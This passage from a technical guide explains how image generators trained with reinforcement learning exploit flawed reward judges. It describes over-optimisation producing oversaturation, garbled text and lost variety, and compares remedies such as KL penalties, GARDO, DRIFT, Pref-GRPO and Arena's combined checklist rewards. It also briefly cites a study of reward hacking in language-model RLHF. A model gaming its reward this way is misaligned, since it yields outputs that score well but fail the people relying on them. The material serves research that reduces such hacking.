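| Artefacts that come and go during training | Unstable training | Compare checkpoints a few epochs apart |
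| Training reward rises while other scores stall or fall | Over-optimisation of any kind | Return to earlier checkpoints and ask people to compare them |

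## Limiting how far the generator moves

A flawed judge can still improve a generator if training doesn't optimise too heavily for its scores. GRPO clips each update, but hundreds of small updates can add up to a large change. Developers therefore penalise the generator for moving away from the base model, stop training early, or change the parts of training that exaggerate the judge's errors.

### The KL penalty

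The KL penalty subtracts β·KL from the reward. To see what β does, take two pictures, A and B, for the same prompt. He and colleagues show that the best possible generator under this objective makes them in the ratio

p(A)/p(B) = [ p_ref(A)/p_ref(B) ] · exp( (r_A − r_B)/β )

Suppose the reference model makes images A and B equally often, and A scores 0.02 higher. With the penalty weight β at 0.04, A becomes 1.6 times as common as B. At 0.01 it becomes 7.4 times as common, and at 0.001 almost 500 million times as common. A small β is fine if A really is better, but if the extra 0.02 comes from a flaw in the judge, the generator will still make A almost every time. The right β depends on the scale of the reward, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

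The first factor in the formula explains why a fixed reference model also hinders real improvement. If the reference model makes image A a thousand times less often than image B, A has to score 6.9β higher to become equally common. This is true whether A is rare because it is malformed or because the base model never learned to make it.

He and colleagues showed the penalty's effect with a counting task. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. Accuracy on ten objects rose from 1% in the base model to 28% after training without a penalty, but only to 9% with the penalty weight β set to 0.04. On the counts used in training, accuracy was 77% without the penalty and 41% with it.

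The penalty helps preserve image quality. *Flow-GRPO* reports that runs with a suitable penalty kept their image quality and reached the same reward as runs without one, but took longer. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which applies the method to discrete flow models, used GenEval as the reward. With β at 0.01, most of the scores not used in training were significantly better than without a penalty. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a β of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2 when FLUX.2-klein trained on several rewards at once, without lowering any of the final rewards. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal variety and at equal reward. It found that the penalty made training more robust but still did worse than the paper's own method, which has no penalty.

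The penalty is weaker at protecting variety. Liu and colleagues point out that training computes it only on pictures the generator currently makes. If the generator has stopped making watercolours, for example, the batch contains none, and the penalty can't correct the loss. The method DDRL, listed in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, measures the divergence the other way round, as the average over real pictures of log(p_data/p_new). This becomes very large if the generator stops making something that the data contains. Reducing it amounts to ordinary training on real pictures, which was also part of ReFL's reward training.

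### Early stopping

The alternative that needs the fewest resources is to save checkpoints during training and keep the one whose pictures people like best. This works with every training method. It requires some storage, though not much for a LoRA, and time for people to compare pictures.

The right time to stop training varies greatly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1 [dev] with HPSv2 as the reward, and the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. Hong and colleagues' run with a human preference score lasted until about step 1,200. Scores from other models don't always reveal the problem, either. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 version tended to make oversaturated pictures, yet it scored higher than the base model on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, none of which they had used in training.

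Early stopping also gives up any later improvement. According to *Flow-GRPO*, a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because a run with the penalty can continue to a high reward without the same loss of quality. A developer who can train for longer should therefore use the penalty and still compare checkpoints.

### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO, a method He and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to keep the protection of a KL penalty without slowing progress. It applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious.

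To find them, it asks whether other judges agree with the reward. For each picture, the program calculates a win rate w, the share of the batch that the picture beats on a given score. The uncertainty is

U = w(training reward) − average of w(other judges)

The other scores come from ImageReward and the LAION predictor, which take little compute to run. Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on legible text but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the LAION score. Its uncertainty is 0.9 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.65, so its high reward probably doesn't reflect a good picture. A sign that beats 90% on text and 85% on both other scores has an uncertainty of only 0.05. At first, GARDO penalises the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. It raises that share by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its highest value in the last 20 epochs,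 and lowers it by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below its lowest value in that period.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. The penalty then no longer limits the generator to what the base model could do. However, with resets, the penalty only slows the generator's movement and doesn't limit how far it eventually moves. If each round of training reaches its optimum, five rounds at β = 0.3 multiply a picture's probability by exp(r/0.3) five times, which is the same as one round at β = 0.06.

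Resets may still lead to a better result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a language-model run with resets at β = 0.3 to one without them at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. With early stopping, however, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty in only one of three runs.

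GARDO's last part rewards variety. An image encoder, DINOv3, turns each picture in a group into a vector, and d is the cosine distance from a picture to its nearest neighbour. If the picture's advantage A is positive, GARDO multiplies it by d. If two pictures both have A = 1, a near-copy of another picture with d = 0.05 would end up with an advantage of 0.05, while a more distinctive picture with d = 0.30 would end up with 0.30. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a low-scoring picture gains nothing from being unusual.

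The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with either text legibility or the GenEval score as the reward. In the table, variety is the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt. The runs with an ordinary KL penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward and method | Accuracy on the trained task | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
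| Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task about as well as training without a penalty, and avoided most of the damage. Much of its variety came from the component designed to increase it. Without that component, variety on GenEval was only 19.98. In the counting test, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, more than any other version. But the ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 and PickScore results on both tasks. These figures favour that simpler method for developers who care more about how images look than about text or counting.

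He and colleagues also used HPSv2 as the reward for FLUX.1 [dev], a test closer to the aim of improving looks. They report that GARDO achieved the best balance between the reward and other scores, while plain GRPO added unnecessary details to the pictures. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but variety still fell from 21.84 to 14.57.

The selective penalty depends on the other judges detecting flaws that the reward misses. Neither ImageReward nor the LAION predictor reliably detected malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test, so the penalty could easily miss a person with a third arm.

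### Preference mode collapse

A generator can lose variety even when each of its pictures looks good. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. For example, requests for an elderly South Asian woman and a young Middle Eastern man produce two very similar faces, and a request for dim light produces the usual bright picture.

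To measure it, they wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four qualities:

- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, with different features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of faces. A lower score means more varied faces.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 classic art styles. For each generated picture, the program finds the painting in a WikiArt collection with the most similar style, and estimates what share of the collection would turn up if the generator made unlimited pictures. It then divides this by the share for a set of real paintings.
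- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and the program matches the boxes between pictures made from the same prompt and measures how far they overlap. If two boats overlap by 0.6 and 0.2 between two pictures, the similarity is 0.4 and the layout score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three across all pictures.

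The scores for identity, style and tone show whether the generator responds to different prompts. Only the layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of FLUX.1 [dev] with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The table also includes their own method, D2-Align, and a version of DanceGRPO that uses D2-Align's correction.

| Generator | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
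|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the correction | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| D2-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the style score and more than half of the tone score. When twenty people chose which of five generators best reflected the requested variety of tone, they picked D2-Align 33.7% of the time, the base model 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

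### Correcting the direction of the reward

D2-Align starts from an observation about HPSv2.1, which scores a picture by comparing its vector with the prompt's vector. The judge gave a high score to a glossy picture that people rated poorly, and adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered that score. Choosing such words by hand is slow, so Chen and colleagues learn a vector b that does the same job. With e for the prompt's vector, they compute

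e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b, both rescaled to length 1

corrected vector = e₋ + 1.5·(e₊ − e₋)

and score the picture against the corrected vector. The factor of 1.5 moves the vector slightly past e₊.

Chen and colleagues first keep the generator fixed and train b for 3,000 steps to make the generator's own pictures score as highly as possible. They then fix b and train the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score. They attribute the benefit to removing the judge's bias. Because b was trained to favour the base model's pictures, it may also keep the generator close to the base model by giving lower scores to looks that the base model rarely produces.

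In a test with 100 ordinary prompts, 20 people chose among five pictures, each from a different generator. For overall preference, they chose D2-Align's picture 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. Its lead was largest for detail (61.7%) and smallest for colour (29.0%).

The comparison isn't quite even, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps. SRPO, another method that trained for only 20 steps, also beat the base model on three of the four measures of variety, so short training may explain part of the result. DanceGRPO with the correction is a better test, because nothing else in its training changed. It recovered the lost variety, and its GenEval score rose from 0.522 to 0.641.

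But the corrected version's HPSv2.1 score was only 0.319, compared with 0.361 for plain DanceGRPO and 0.310 for the base model. The correction may therefore preserve variety partly by allowing less optimisation. The corrected version's aesthetic, CLIP and GenEval scores were still slightly below the base model's.

### Why variety can disappear even with a good judge

Chen and colleagues blame the judge's biases for the collapse. Liu and colleagues argue that it would happen even with an accurate judge. As β approaches zero, the formula for the best generator puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring picture (a Dirac delta distribution). If people like a red dress slightly more than a blue one, and the judge has learned this correctly, unlimited training will produce only red dresses. Both explanations can be true, but if Liu and colleagues are right, a better judge won't be enough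 to preserve variety.

Their method, DRIFT, from January 2026, changes training in three ways:

- It makes twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together. This sounds like a way to reduce variety, but it removes outliers with extreme rewards, which would otherwise pull the generator sharply towards one kind of picture.
- It adds random noise to the prompt's vectors during training, mostly in the early steps that determine the layout. Adding noise only when someone uses the generator didn't help.
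- It gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group, with an upper limit so that a broken picture can't earn a huge bonus. It normalises the bonus separately from the main reward before adding the two.

Liu and colleagues plot each method's checkpoints as a curve, with reward on one axis and variety on the other. A method is better if it keeps more variety at the same reward. DRIFT had the best overall balance on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows the results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim measures how different the pictures look, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct pictures.

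| Method | SD 1.5: reward | DreamSim | Vendi | SD 3.5 Medium: reward | DreamSim | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 42.1 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 43.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

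DRIFT's lead in DreamSim is partly expected, because training used DreamSim to calculate the bonus. On the Vendi score, which training didn't use, DRIFT is only slightly ahead of the KL penalty on the older generator and of GARDO on the newer one. It reached that variety at a much higher reward, which is an advantage if the reward still reflects quality at that level. The table can't show whether it does, because PickScore was both the training reward and the measure of success.

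All the trained generators lost a lot of variety, including DRIFT's, whose Vendi score fell by about 40% on both base models. DRIFT also takes more compute than ordinary GRPO because it generates extra pictures and calculates variety.

### When GRPO amplifies noise

GRPO itself can make a judge's errors worse. Suppose three pictures for the same prompt score 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, which are so close that the order may be chance. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.302, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.00082, which gives advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages, so training pushes the generator as hard for a meaningless difference as for a large one.

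Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. They argue that it explains why HPSv2, whose scores within a group are especially close together, led to reward hacking sooner than UnifiedReward did.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with comparisons. A multimodal judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With FLUX.1 [dev], this raised the score on UniGenBench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, from 61.3 to 69.5. Training on UnifiedReward's ordinary scores raised it only to 63.6, and training on HPSv2 lowered it to 58.8. Pref-GRPO also had the highest PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores. Training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward's scores made them unnaturally dark, but Pref-GRPO did neither.

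But this explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks three nearly equal pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Outliers do have less influence under Pref-GRPO. In a group of eight, one picture that scores above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary GRPO. If a judge ranks all eight under Pref-GRPO, the best picture gets only 1.53.

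Wang and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison without the new judge. They converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates by checking which picture in each pair scored higher. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.6 to 64.3. The conversion seems to make training more stable, while most of the improvement in following prompts comes from a judge that takes both pictures as input together.

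Comparing pairs takes more time. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with eight pictures per prompt, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with 16. The method tolerates random mistakes, since reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.9. A consistent bias is harder to deal with, because if the judge prefers the more saturated picture in every pair, saturated pictures will have the highest win rates.

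He and colleagues suggest leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The three nearly equal pictures then have advantages of −0.001, 0 and 0.001 and barely affect training. The change needs no extra computation and works with any score. In their test with text accuracy as the reward, it raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. But the base model had an HPSv3 of 9.70, so amplified noise accounted for only a small part of the drop.

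### Smoothing the judge's steep directions

Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT can exploit places where the judge's score rises steeply. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure this danger as sharpness, the largest drop in score that a small change to the picture can cause:

sharpness = r(x) − lowest r among pictures within distance ρ of x

Searching all nearby pictures would take too long, so they take one small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest.

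As Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other judges, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This supports the idea that generators exploit steep directions but doesn't prove it, because several things change together during training.

The remedy, which doesn't require retraining the judge, is to train on the lowest score among a picture's near neighbours instead of the picture's own score. Suppose picture A scores 0.30 and its lowest-scoring neighbour 0.29, while picture B scores 0.32 and its lowest-scoring neighbour 0.25. Ordinary training favours B, but smoothed training favours A because its score doesn't depend on a fragile detail. Kim and Sim do the same with the generator's weights, changing them slightly to lower the score before computing the update.

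Smoothing helped most where ordinary training had gone worst. Ordinary AlignProp training left Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a lower PickScore than the base model. With smoothing, its PickScore rose above the base model's and its ImageReward score went from 0.03 to 0.53. On newer generators the gains were small. For Stable Diffusion 3 trained with ReFL, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with smoothing. Seventeen people compared pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and preferred the look of the smoothed versions about 57% to 65% of the time. Kim and Sim consider this user study too small to be conclusive.

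Smoothing doesn't reliably keep the generator close to the base model. Kim and Sim measured the distance between the tuned generator's pictures and the base model's with FID, a standard comparison of image features. Smoothing reduced the distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune, a related method. Smoothing also needs extra gradient calculations for every update. Kim and Sim tested it only with methods that use the judge's gradient, and left methods such as DDPO and Diffusion-DPO to future work.

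A similar idea has worked for language models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds to each update an extra pass with slightly changed weights. With early stopping, this method produced better results than a KL penalty in all three runs and took less time.

### Choosing a remedy

Every run should use early stopping. When using GRPO to improve the look of pictures, a sensible first choice is to add a small KL penalty and remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This combination is simple and did well on the picture-quality scores in He and colleagues' tests. The other methods are worth the extra work when a particular problem remains.

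| Remedy | Extra cost | Choose it for | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Checkpoints and people's time | Any training method | Losing the improvement that would have come later |
| KL penalty | A pass through the reference model, and longer training | Keeping the base model's quality | Loss of variety, and slow learning of anything the base model rarely makes |
| GARDO | Two small judges and an image encoder | Learning a new skill, such as legible text, without spoiling the pictures | Faults that all the judges miss |
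| D2-Align's correction | 3,000 steps to learn one vector | HPSv2.1's preference for glossy pictures | Biases of other judges, until someone learns a vector for them |
| DRIFT | Twice as many pictures per prompt | Offering users several different pictures | A large loss of variety compared with the base model |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | None | Judges whose scores lie close together | Most other reward hacking |
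| Pref-GRPO | Two to four times the reward computation | Judges that compare pictures better than they score them | Consistent biases |
| Smoothing | Extra gradient calculations | ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp | Movement away from the base model |

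## Building a reward that is harder to exploit

Early stopping and KL penalties limit the damage from a flawed reward, but they don't fix its flaws. A developer can also build the reward from several judges. A picture that exploits one judge then loses points with another, but only if the judges check different things.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that sums the scores of four public preference judges: PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on this sum, Gemini 3 Flash chose its pictures over the base model's only 38.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% after training on PickScore alone. For FLUX.1 [dev], the figures were 51.0% with the sum and 60.8% with PickScore alone. By the team's account, the sum did worse because all four judges favour attractive pictures over accurate ones, and adding their scores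 strengthens this bias.

PickScore combined with a checklist of what the prompt asked for did better than the four-judge sum. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, people preferred it to the sum in 70.2% of comparisons and to the base model in 55.9%. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues extended the idea in their work for Arena. Their study is the most detailed so far of how to combine rewards for strong generators.

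### The four parts of Arena's reward

**The preference model** is Qwen3.6-27B, a multimodal model that the team trained on about 5 million human votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. The team first removed careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise, to make the score less sensitive to such details. These changes are small compared with the oversaturation that reward hacking can produce, so they may not help much against it.

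Each vote covers the whole picture, so a prettier picture can win even if something is missing from it. When the team trained FLUX.2 [dev] on this score alone, its pictures matched their prompts less and less closely, while their aesthetic ratings held up.

**The faithfulness checklist** makes up for this. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

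Some questions depend on others. One prompt asks for a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, which gives 16 questions. If the answer to "Are there skulls in the image?" is no, the program also marks "Are the skulls tiny?" and "Are the skulls part of the mandala?" as no, without asking them. A picture that is right in every other respect then scores 13/16, or 0.81. A picture without the mandala fails eight questions. Without these dependencies, the judge might look at the wrong object and answer yes to a follow-up question. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a generator trained without them won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with them.

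**The constraint checklist** covers things that shouldn't be in the picture. Faithfulness questions don't penalise extra objects, and an extra object can make a requested one easier to recognise. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. For a logo with "no background", the checklist includes questions about whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of unrequested objects.

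**The detectors** look for exploits that the team has already seen. To find these, they trained a version with the other three parts and examined 205 of its failures. Two problems kept coming up:

- The generator added garbled text that nobody had asked for, in one case on a napkin.
- It drifted towards photographic realism, even when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow.

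The text detector needs only the finished picture. Too much realism is hard to judge from one picture, so the realism detector compares the finished picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt and determines which looks more like a photograph. It does this in both orders, because the result may be biased towards whichever picture comes first.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Adding raw scores gives the most influence to whichever judge has the widest range. Suppose picture A has a preference score of 10 and a faithfulness score of 0.6, and picture B has 9 and 0.9. The sums are 10.6 and 9.9, so A wins, although B follows the prompt much better. Separate normalisation subtracts each score's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding:

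normalised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

If preference has a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and faithfulness has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standardised scores add up to 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for A and −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 for B, so B now ranks higher.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea in *GDPO*, a paper on language models. They noticed that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. For example, if two outputs are scored on two pass/fail tests and one output fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalises the reward from each test separately, so passing both earns twice the advantage of passing one.

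The gain for pictures seems to be small. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a generator trained this way beat one trained on a plain weighted sum in 51.3% of comparisons. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify meaningless differences, as it does in GRPO. Ban and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, where scores vary more than among pictures for one prompt.

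### Gates and the one-sided veto

Unrequested details aren't always a fault. If someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, the generator can reasonably add flowers or a person walking. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labelled each training prompt as strict (such as "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background"), neutral, or open (such as "cat in red moccasins"). The constraint score counts only for the 3,140 strict prompts.

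Two authors checked the labels on 400 other prompts, and their judgement of whether a prompt was strict matched the model's for 89.5% of them. But they agreed with only 100 of the model's 120 strict labels. About one in six strict labels may therefore lead to penalties for additions that a person would have allowed.

The detectors have gates too. The one for realism applies only if the prompt asks for a style that isn't photographic.

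After normalisation, the total reward is

R = preference + faithfulness + constraint

with equal weights. Suppose a picture for a strict prompt has a preference score of +1.2, a faithfulness score of +0.5 and a constraint score of −0.3. Its total is 1.4. If a detector finds garbled text, the preference score drops to zero and the total falls to 0.2. A negative preference score stays as it is. With −0.8 instead of +1.2, the total is −0.6 whether or not a detector finds anything. As a formula, with v equal to 1 if any relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise,

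preference after veto = preference − v·max(preference, 0)

The veto is one-sided in that passing a detector adds nothing to the reward. If it did, the generator could raise its reward by producing dull pictures with no text. The drawback is that the detectors have no effect on pictures with a below-average preference score, which may be about half of each batch. Garbled text in those pictures is not penalised unless one of the checklists covers it.

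*GDPO* describes a similar way to prioritise one goal, in which a language model earns an easy reward only if it reaches a set score on a harder one. Giving the harder reward more weight often wasn't enough, because the models kept improving on the easier one.

Ban and colleagues then used DiffusionNFT to train a LoRA on the total. They also included a small KL penalty and compared several checkpoints, so the reward wasn't the only protection against over-optimisation.

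### What each part contributed

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained versions of FLUX.2 [dev] with the base model on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons. The table gives the win rates, where 0.5 means no difference. The team ran every experiment with their own preference model and again with PickScore.

| Reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
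|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| With the gated constraint | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| With the detectors as well | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two LoRAs | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Adding the faithfulness checklist to a preference model helped in all four columns. But the checklist can't replace the preference model, because training on faithfulness alone gave a win rate of only 0.366 and washed out detail. The constraint checklist clearly helped in two columns and made almost no difference in the other two.

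The detectors changed why the generator won but didn't raise its win rate. With them, 9% of its wins came from cleaner text, up from 3% without them, and 16% came from better faithfulness, up from 9%. The detectors may therefore have worked as intended but made the pictures worse in other ways. Counting garbled pictures before and after adding the detectors would be a more direct test.

The team also tested how they had combined the parts. These are Gemini's win rates:

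| Choice | Arena model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applied to every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| Constraint applied to strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Detectors applied to every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| Detectors applied where relevant | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Points for passing the detectors | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

GPT-5.4 favoured the same option in every case. The veto made the largest difference. Ban and colleagues say this is because points for passing a detector give the generator something new to exploit. Normalisation may also have contributed. If 95% of pictures pass a detector, a picture that fails is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, which would outweigh everything else in the reward.

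More preference data also helped. With the gated constraint but no detectors, the win rate was 0.537 when the preference model was trained on 10,000 pairs, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Most of the improvement came from the first 100,000 pairs, which is encouraging for developers who don't run a public leaderboard. They could also start from the 1,000 training prompts that the team selected for release. With these prompts and PickScore, the averaged version reached 0.615, close to the 0.626 it reached with all 10,000.

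### Ideogram 4

The team repeated the experiment on Ideogram 4, a generator known for rendering text well. Training damaged this ability, so they added a reward for text to every run. A multimodal model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt. Each phrase the user asked for earns 0.5 for an exact match, up to 0.3 for a near match and up to 0.2 for the share of its words that appear.

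With the Arena preference model, adding faithfulness raised Gemini's win rate from 0.266 to 0.401, and adding the gated constraint raised it to 0.553. The order was the same as for FLUX.2 [dev], but the checklists mattered much more. The team saw no clear exploits in the final version, so they didn't add detectors.

With GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, the win rates were 0.285, 0.579 and 0.623. GPT-5.4 and Gemini agreed on the worst and best versions but differed by 18 percentage points on the middle one, which Gemini rated well below the base model and GPT-5.4 rated well above it. Small differences in the other results therefore deserve some caution.

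### Averaging LoRAs trained on different rewards

The best version of FLUX.2 [dev] came from averaging two LoRAs, one trained with the detectors and one without. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, had introduced this way of combining rewards. They trained copies of a model from the same starting weights, each on a different reward, and mixed the results:

weights = λ·weights₁ + (1 − λ)·weights₂

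The developer can choose λ after training, whereas a weighted sum of rewards needs a new run for every mixture. The method relies on the mixed model scoring at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models. If they score 8 and 4 on a reward, an equal mixture should score at least 6. Nothing guarantees this, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The condition held across the team's tests on text, pictures and simulated movement, probably because fine-tuning leaves the copies' weights close together, but it fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

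Ban and colleagues used an equal mixture. Their two versions had similar win rates but failed on different prompts. The version without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the version with detectors on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The mixture won 56% of the comparisons on prompts that only the version without detectors had lost, and 40% on prompts that only the version with detectors had lost. Some of this recovery would happen by chance, since the team chose prompts on which one version had done badly.

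Mixing two checkpoints from the same run is a better control. This gave 0.644 with the Arena preference model and 0.561 with PickScore, compared with 0.660 and 0.626 for the two different rewards. The PickScore difference is fairly convincing, but the Arena difference is small enough to be chance.

### How far to trust the Arena results

The team ran each experiment only once, so another random seed might change the ranking of versions with similar results. They also tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the best one, using the same 1,000 prompts to choose the checkpoint and to measure its win rate. If the five were equally good and their errors independent, this would inflate the reported win rate by about 1.5 points. The real effect is probably smaller because the errors are correlated, and it also inflates the win rates of the weaker rewards.

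A test on 791 prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints supports the main findings. The averaged version won 60.1% of comparisons, against 52.7% for preference alone. But adding the gated constraint to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%. Ban and colleagues suspect that these prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

The most important evidence is people's votes on Arena's live leaderboard, where FLUX.2 [dev] reached 1,190.3 points with the two checklists but no averaging. Most of its 69-point gain therefore came from this simpler reward. The last 12 points, gained with averaging, are within the margin of error of about 13.

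The greatest weakness of the detectors is that someone has to notice an exploit before writing a question about it. A generator trained with them may find another exploit, and the developer would then have to examine a new set of failures. The same Qwen model also answers every checklist and detector question, so none of them will penalise a fault it can't detect. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier Qwen model agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 checklist questions. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a generator could still learn to exploit the remaining errors.

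### Learning the questions from people's choices

Arena's checklists come from the prompt, so they cover what the user asked for but not what makes a picture attractive. *RubricRL* (2025) tried to cover both. For each prompt, GPT-o4-mini wrote about ten criteria, including aesthetic ones, and marked each picture pass or fail on every criterion. The reward was the average of these marks. Nothing in this process checks whether people care about the criteria.

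*AutoRubric-T2I* learns its criteria from 256 pairs of pictures in which people had chosen a winner. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains the choice and turns the explanation into general rules. A judge then gives both pictures a score s for each rule, which is its probability of answering "yes". The method fits a weight w for every rule so that the weighted scores predict people's choices:

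P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w·(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a readable score. Suppose two rules have weights of 2 and 1. Picture A scores 0.9 and 0.4 on them, and picture B scores 0.5 and 0.7. A's weighted total is higher by 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of winning. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero, and the method discards those rules. Gemini then writes new rules based on pairs that the remaining rules rank incorrectly.

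On MMRB2, a collection of human choices from outside the training data, Qwen3-VL-8B with these rules agreed with people 62.5% of the time. HPSv3 reached 59.4%, as did Qwen3-VL-8B when asked directly which picture was better. HPSv3 was still well ahead on its own test set, with 74.0% against 63.9%. The rules barely helped a stronger judge, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 70.8% to 71.4%.

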